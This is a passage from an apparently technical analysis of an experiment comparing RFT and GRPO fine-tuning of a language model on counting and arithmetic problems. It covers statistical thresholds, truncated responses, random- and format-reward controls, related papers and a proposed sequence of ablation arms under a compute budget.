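2 × √( (1.06² + 1.66²) / 2 ) = 2.8

| Prompt set | RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead | Threshold | Lead on the OOD test |
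|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 |

All three leads pass. The original plan included only the curated comparison, which is the only one with unequal rollouts. Chaudhry added the other two after seeing the test results. Post hoc comparisons can mislead when a researcher picks the favourable ones, but here the runs already existed, there were only three prompt sets, and GRPO leads on all of them. The extra rollouts on curated prompts are therefore unlikely to explain GRPO's lead.

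The criterion is looser than it may appear. With three seeds per arm, normally distributed scores and no true difference, the measured difference would exceed the threshold by chance about 7% of the time. The sign condition adds little, since chance would satisfy it half the time. The threshold is also too low for comparisons between RFT arms, because the RFT seeds share one draw of rollouts. This helps explain why a 3.7-point gain from mixed data counted for RFT while a 4.4-point gain did not count for GRPO, whose seeds on the easy set ranged from 70.0% to 77.7%.

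Testing the same model on a different machine changed its score by up to 2.3 points. GRPO's leads are well above that, but the effects of curation and mixed data are not. Iterated RFT, which repeated the sampling for three rounds, gained 3.2 points, which is also not well above 2.3.

### Unfinished responses

GRPO's models wrote longer responses than RFT's and hit the token limit more often, and Chaudhry scored every unfinished response as wrong. To bound the effect of this, Chaudhry calculated GRPO's lead under two extreme assumptions. The lower bound counts all of RFT's unfinished responses as correct and all of GRPO's as wrong, and the upper bound does the opposite. On curated prompts, 3.1% of RFT's test responses and 7.6% of GRPO's were unfinished, so the lead is between 7.8 and 18.4 points. It is at least 6.0 points on the easy set and 7.2 on the mixed set.

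On the OOD test, the same calculation does not establish which method did better. On curated prompts, 14.8% of RFT's responses and 34.8% of GRPO's were unfinished, so GRPO's observed lead of 3.0 points could be anything from −12 to +38. Even the 8.3-point lead on easy prompts could be slightly negative. Chaudhry therefore draws no OOD conclusion. The same uncertainty weakens the success criterion, half of which depends on the sign of this difference.

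When a later evaluation allowed 8,704 tokens, GRPO's lead on curated prompts grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the OOD test. This suggests the shorter limit had hidden some of GRPO's ability, but 11–31% of its OOD responses were still unfinished.

Researchers have not settled why GRPO's responses grow longer. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, point out that the standard version of GRPO divides each response's advantage by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Chaudhry used a version that averages over all the tokens in a batch instead, and the responses still grew, so the division by length can't be the whole explanation in that case.

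### Rewards that ignore correctness

Chaudhry used two control runs on the mixed prompts to check whether GRPO's gain depended on rewarding correct answers. One assigned rewards of 0 and 1 at random, and the other gave 1 for any finished response with an explicit answer, right or wrong.

| Model | Test, greedy | Test, sampled | GSM8K, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.3% | 42.5% | 88.0% |
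| Random reward | 47.7% | 33.6% | 85.0% |
| Format reward | 63.7% | 60.3% | 93.2% |
| RFT, mixed | 69.6% | 54.4% | 90.9% |
| GRPO, mixed | 78.8% | 77.1% | 92.7% |

Neither control improved on the base model's greedy accuracy, the main measure, so GRPO's gain on that measure depends on rewarding correct answers. Because a random reward is independent of the response, its expected gradient is zero, so the drop of almost 20 points probably comes from 300 noisy updates at a fairly high learning rate with no KL penalty. Each control had only one seed, but the differences from the ordinary reward are large.

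With sampling at temperature 1, however, the format reward alone raised accuracy by 17.8 points, more than any RFT arm did. On GSM8K, it did about as well as GRPO, so better formatting could account for all of GRPO's 4.7-point gain there. Without this control, a reader might take that gain as evidence that counting practice improves general arithmetic. GRPO's lead over RFT on the mixed set also grows from 9.2 points with greedy decoding to 22.7 with sampling, so part of the sampled lead may come from formatting.

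GRPO didn't increase the number of problems the model could solve with many attempts. On the first 100 test problems, the base model solved 98.0% at least once in 64 tries, and the GRPO arms solved 95.7–96.7%. GRPO mainly made the model more reliable on problems the base model already solved occasionally.

### How strong was the RFT baseline?

Despite its tuning, single-round RFT hardly changed greedy accuracy. Its three arms scored between 65.9% and 69.6%, against 67.3% for the base model. GRPO therefore beat RFT by about as much as it beat the base model, and its lead over RFT may be due as much to the weakness of this form of RFT as to the strength of GRPO.

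Chaudhry's search did not vary the mix of responses, which is a likely weakness. RFT kept every correct rollout, so the mixed set contained an average of about 17 responses for each hard prompt and about 112 for each of the others. GRPO drew eight rollouts each time it visited a prompt, regardless of difficulty. GRPO's gains came mostly from hard problems, on which the base model scored 29.0%, the RFT arms 23.3–29.7% and the GRPO arms 40.7–58.0%. Limiting the number of responses per prompt would give hard prompts more weight in RFT and might narrow the gap. Chaudhry suggests this test but had no compute left to run it.

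The experiment also used only one task family and one base model, and trained only LoRA weights. Other tasks might give a smaller gap or none, and two earlier papers report such results.

### Why other studies find a smaller gap

Xiong and colleagues found that RFT with fresh rollouts at every iteration nearly matched GRPO in mathematics. Samineni and colleagues go further and argue that GRPO is a form of filtered supervised training. They point out that, in the usual set-up, a verifier scores only the finished response and every token in it receives the same advantage. With a reward of 0 or 1, GRPO treats all correct responses to a prompt alike and all wrong ones alike, much as SFT would if it could also train on examples to avoid.

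The derivation is correct, but the result is supervised fine-tuning only in a loose sense. The version closest to GRPO samples fresh responses throughout training, drops groups that are all right or all wrong, clips its updates and trains against wrong answers. It differs from GRPO mainly in weighting every right response +0.5 and every wrong one −0.5. If one response in eight is correct, GRPO gives it a weight of +2.65 and each wrong one −0.38, so the two sides balance. With equal weights, the wrong responses together count seven times as much as the correct one.

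| | Chaudhry | Xiong and colleagues | Samineni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | 73 or 100 | About 860,000 | About 7,500 or 8,000 |
| Fresh rollouts in the supervised-style arm | None, or three rounds | Every iteration | Every iteration |
| Use of each response | Four or eight passes | One iteration | One iteration |
| Wrong responses | Left out | Left out | Used in the closest arm |
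| GRPO's lead over the closest arm | 7.7 points | 0.2 and 0.8 points | −1.3 to 5.5 points on the tasks used for training |

The sampling schedule is the most likely explanation for the difference between these results. Even three rounds of sampling closed part of Chaudhry's gap, and GRPO refreshed its samples 300 times. The small number of prompts could also matter, since four or eight passes over responses to the same 100 problems make memorising easier than a steady supply of new ones would. Decoding can't explain the disagreement, because Xiong and colleagues used sampling at test time, and doing so made Chaudhry's gap larger.

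Small implementation choices also affect how close RFT comes to GRPO. The version that Xiong and colleagues found nearly equal to GRPO corrects for samples that are a few updates old and clips large changes. Without these additions, RFT averaged 52.3 on the Qwen model, 4.0 points below GRPO. RFT did even worse when it used the correction without clipping.

Even when both arms draw new samples throughout training, the benefit of using incorrect responses varies a great deal. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with updates that used only correct or only incorrect responses. The table combines some of its results with those of the other two papers.

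| Study | Model and test | Correct responses only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three mathematics tests | 56.1 | 56.3 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH | 74.1 | 76.3 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 75.0 | 78.2 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Countdown | 44.0 | 37.7 |
| Samineni and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B, Countdown | 53.6 | 71.4 |

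On Countdown, GRPO trailed by 6.3 points with the smaller model and led by 17.9 with the larger one. Adding wrong responses to the larger model's positive-only arm raised its score to 65.9, which suggests that wrong responses mattered there. These are single scores with no measure of variation across seeds, and the paper describes a 15-point difference on MATH-500 as slight, so its general claim of similar performance calls for some caution.

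Zhu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with its long reasoning switched off. Training only on correct responses did not improve the model, while GRPO raised its MATH accuracy to 93.9%, almost the level it reaches with long reasoning. Training only on wrong responses raised it to 94.0%, but the same approach scored zero in Samineni and colleagues' Countdown experiments. A plausible reason for the difference is that pushing a model away from its mistakes helps only if its next most likely responses are often correct.

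### A ladder of arms

The 7.7-point gap that remains between iterated RFT and GRPO in Chaudhry's comparison has several possible causes. A series of experimental arms, each differing from the previous one by a single feature, could separate most of them.

| Arm | What changes | Confound isolated | What remains bundled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on external text | Starting point | None | Everything below |
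| One-shot RFT | The base model writes the responses | Authorship | Length, style and solution method |
| Iterated RFT | New rollouts for each of a few rounds | Stale samples, in part | Optimiser restarts between rounds |
| Per-step positive-only updates | New rollouts at every step | The remaining staleness | Number of passes and step size |
| Full GRPO | Wrong rollouts lower probabilities | Use of failures | Prompt weighting, unless the arms match it |

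To keep the arms comparable, external solutions should cover only prompts for which the base model also produced a correct response, with the same number of solutions per prompt in both arms. They should also pass the same verifier. Otherwise, switching from external solutions to one-shot RFT would also remove the hardest prompts and any wrong solutions. Iterated RFT should divide the one-shot arm's rollouts and optimiser steps among its rounds, so that it gets fresh text but no extra training.

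Comparing iterated RFT with per-step updates is harder to control, because per-step updates use each response once instead of over several passes. A researcher could hold the number of response presentations constant, but not the number of distinct responses as well. Each arm also needs its own learning-rate search, and the best rates may differ.

The weights in the positive-only arm determine what the final comparison with GRPO measures. Suppose two of eight rollouts are correct, so GRPO gives each correct rollout a weight of +1.73 and each incorrect one −0.58. Setting the negative weights to zero and changing nothing else removes a fraction p of the prompt's expected gradient, where p is its success rate. A prompt with p = 0.25 loses a quarter of its gradient and one with p = 0.75 loses three quarters, so the change would also shift training towards hard prompts.

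Dividing the reward by the group's standard deviation without subtracting the mean avoids this. Each correct rollout then has a weight of 1/0.43 = 2.31 and each wrong one has zero. The expected gradient is

0.25 × 2.31 = 0.58

times the average gradient of a correct response, the same as GRPO's in large groups. The two arms would then weight prompts equally and differ only in whether they learn from the contrast between right and wrong rollouts. Both would have to skip groups in which every rollout is correct, since the standard deviation is zero.

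Xie, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning*, built a similar sequence inside RL. They began with one rollout per prompt and a reward of 1 or 0, which amounts to positive-only training on fresh samples. To add GRPO's advantage without adding training text, they computed it from eight rollouts but trained on only the first. Across three small models and two mathematics datasets, this improved test accuracy by 0 to 10 points. Raising the number of rollouts from 1 to 64 then added another 4 to 17 points. An experiment that introduced the advantage and the larger groups together could not have separated these gains. *NFT* (2025) provides another version of the top comparison, reporting that online supervised training matched GRPO once it learned from wrong responses as well as right ones.

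The measured effect of each step in the ladder depends on the order of the steps. Training on failed responses may help when the samples are fresh and hurt when they are old, as in Pan's runs on outdated rollouts, so adding failures before refreshing the samples could give a different result. Chaudhry's figure of about 30% for iterated RFT therefore applies to one path from RFT to GRPO. An experiment with four arms, pairing either fresh or old samples with either correct responses only or all responses, would show whether the two effects depend on each other.

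### What a small budget should buy first

A researcher who can't run the whole ladder should keep the two arms whose difference needs explaining and add per-step positive-only updates between them. For ordinary SFT and RL, the three arms would be SFT on external text, per-step positive-only updates and GRPO. The middle arm runs in the same program as GRPO, with the same group size and sampling schedule, so those two are the easiest to compare without confounds. Adding the middle arm also shows whether most of the gap between SFT and GRPO comes from learning from failures or from differences in training text. One-shot RFT should be the next arm added, because it separates the effect of authorship from that of freshness and reuses a single set of rollouts.

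Chaudhry recorded 252.7 hours on an H100 graphics processor for the whole project. The two arms on easy prompts used 71.6 of those hours, including RFT's tuning runs, while three seeds of GRPO on curated prompts used 29.4. Leaving out the easy set would probably have freed enough compute for three seeds of a per-step positive-only arm and some tuning. Chaudhry would have lost the comparison of mixed and easy data, which was inconclusive for GRPO anyway, but learned more about the largest effect in the study.

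Running more seeds should usually take priority over adding prompt sets, because an extra set with one run per arm adds another difference between arms whose reliability is unknown. The format-reward control took only 5.5 hours and changed how two measures were interpreted, so even a small study should include it. Writing down the predictions and the results that would falsify them takes no compute, so a small study should do that too.
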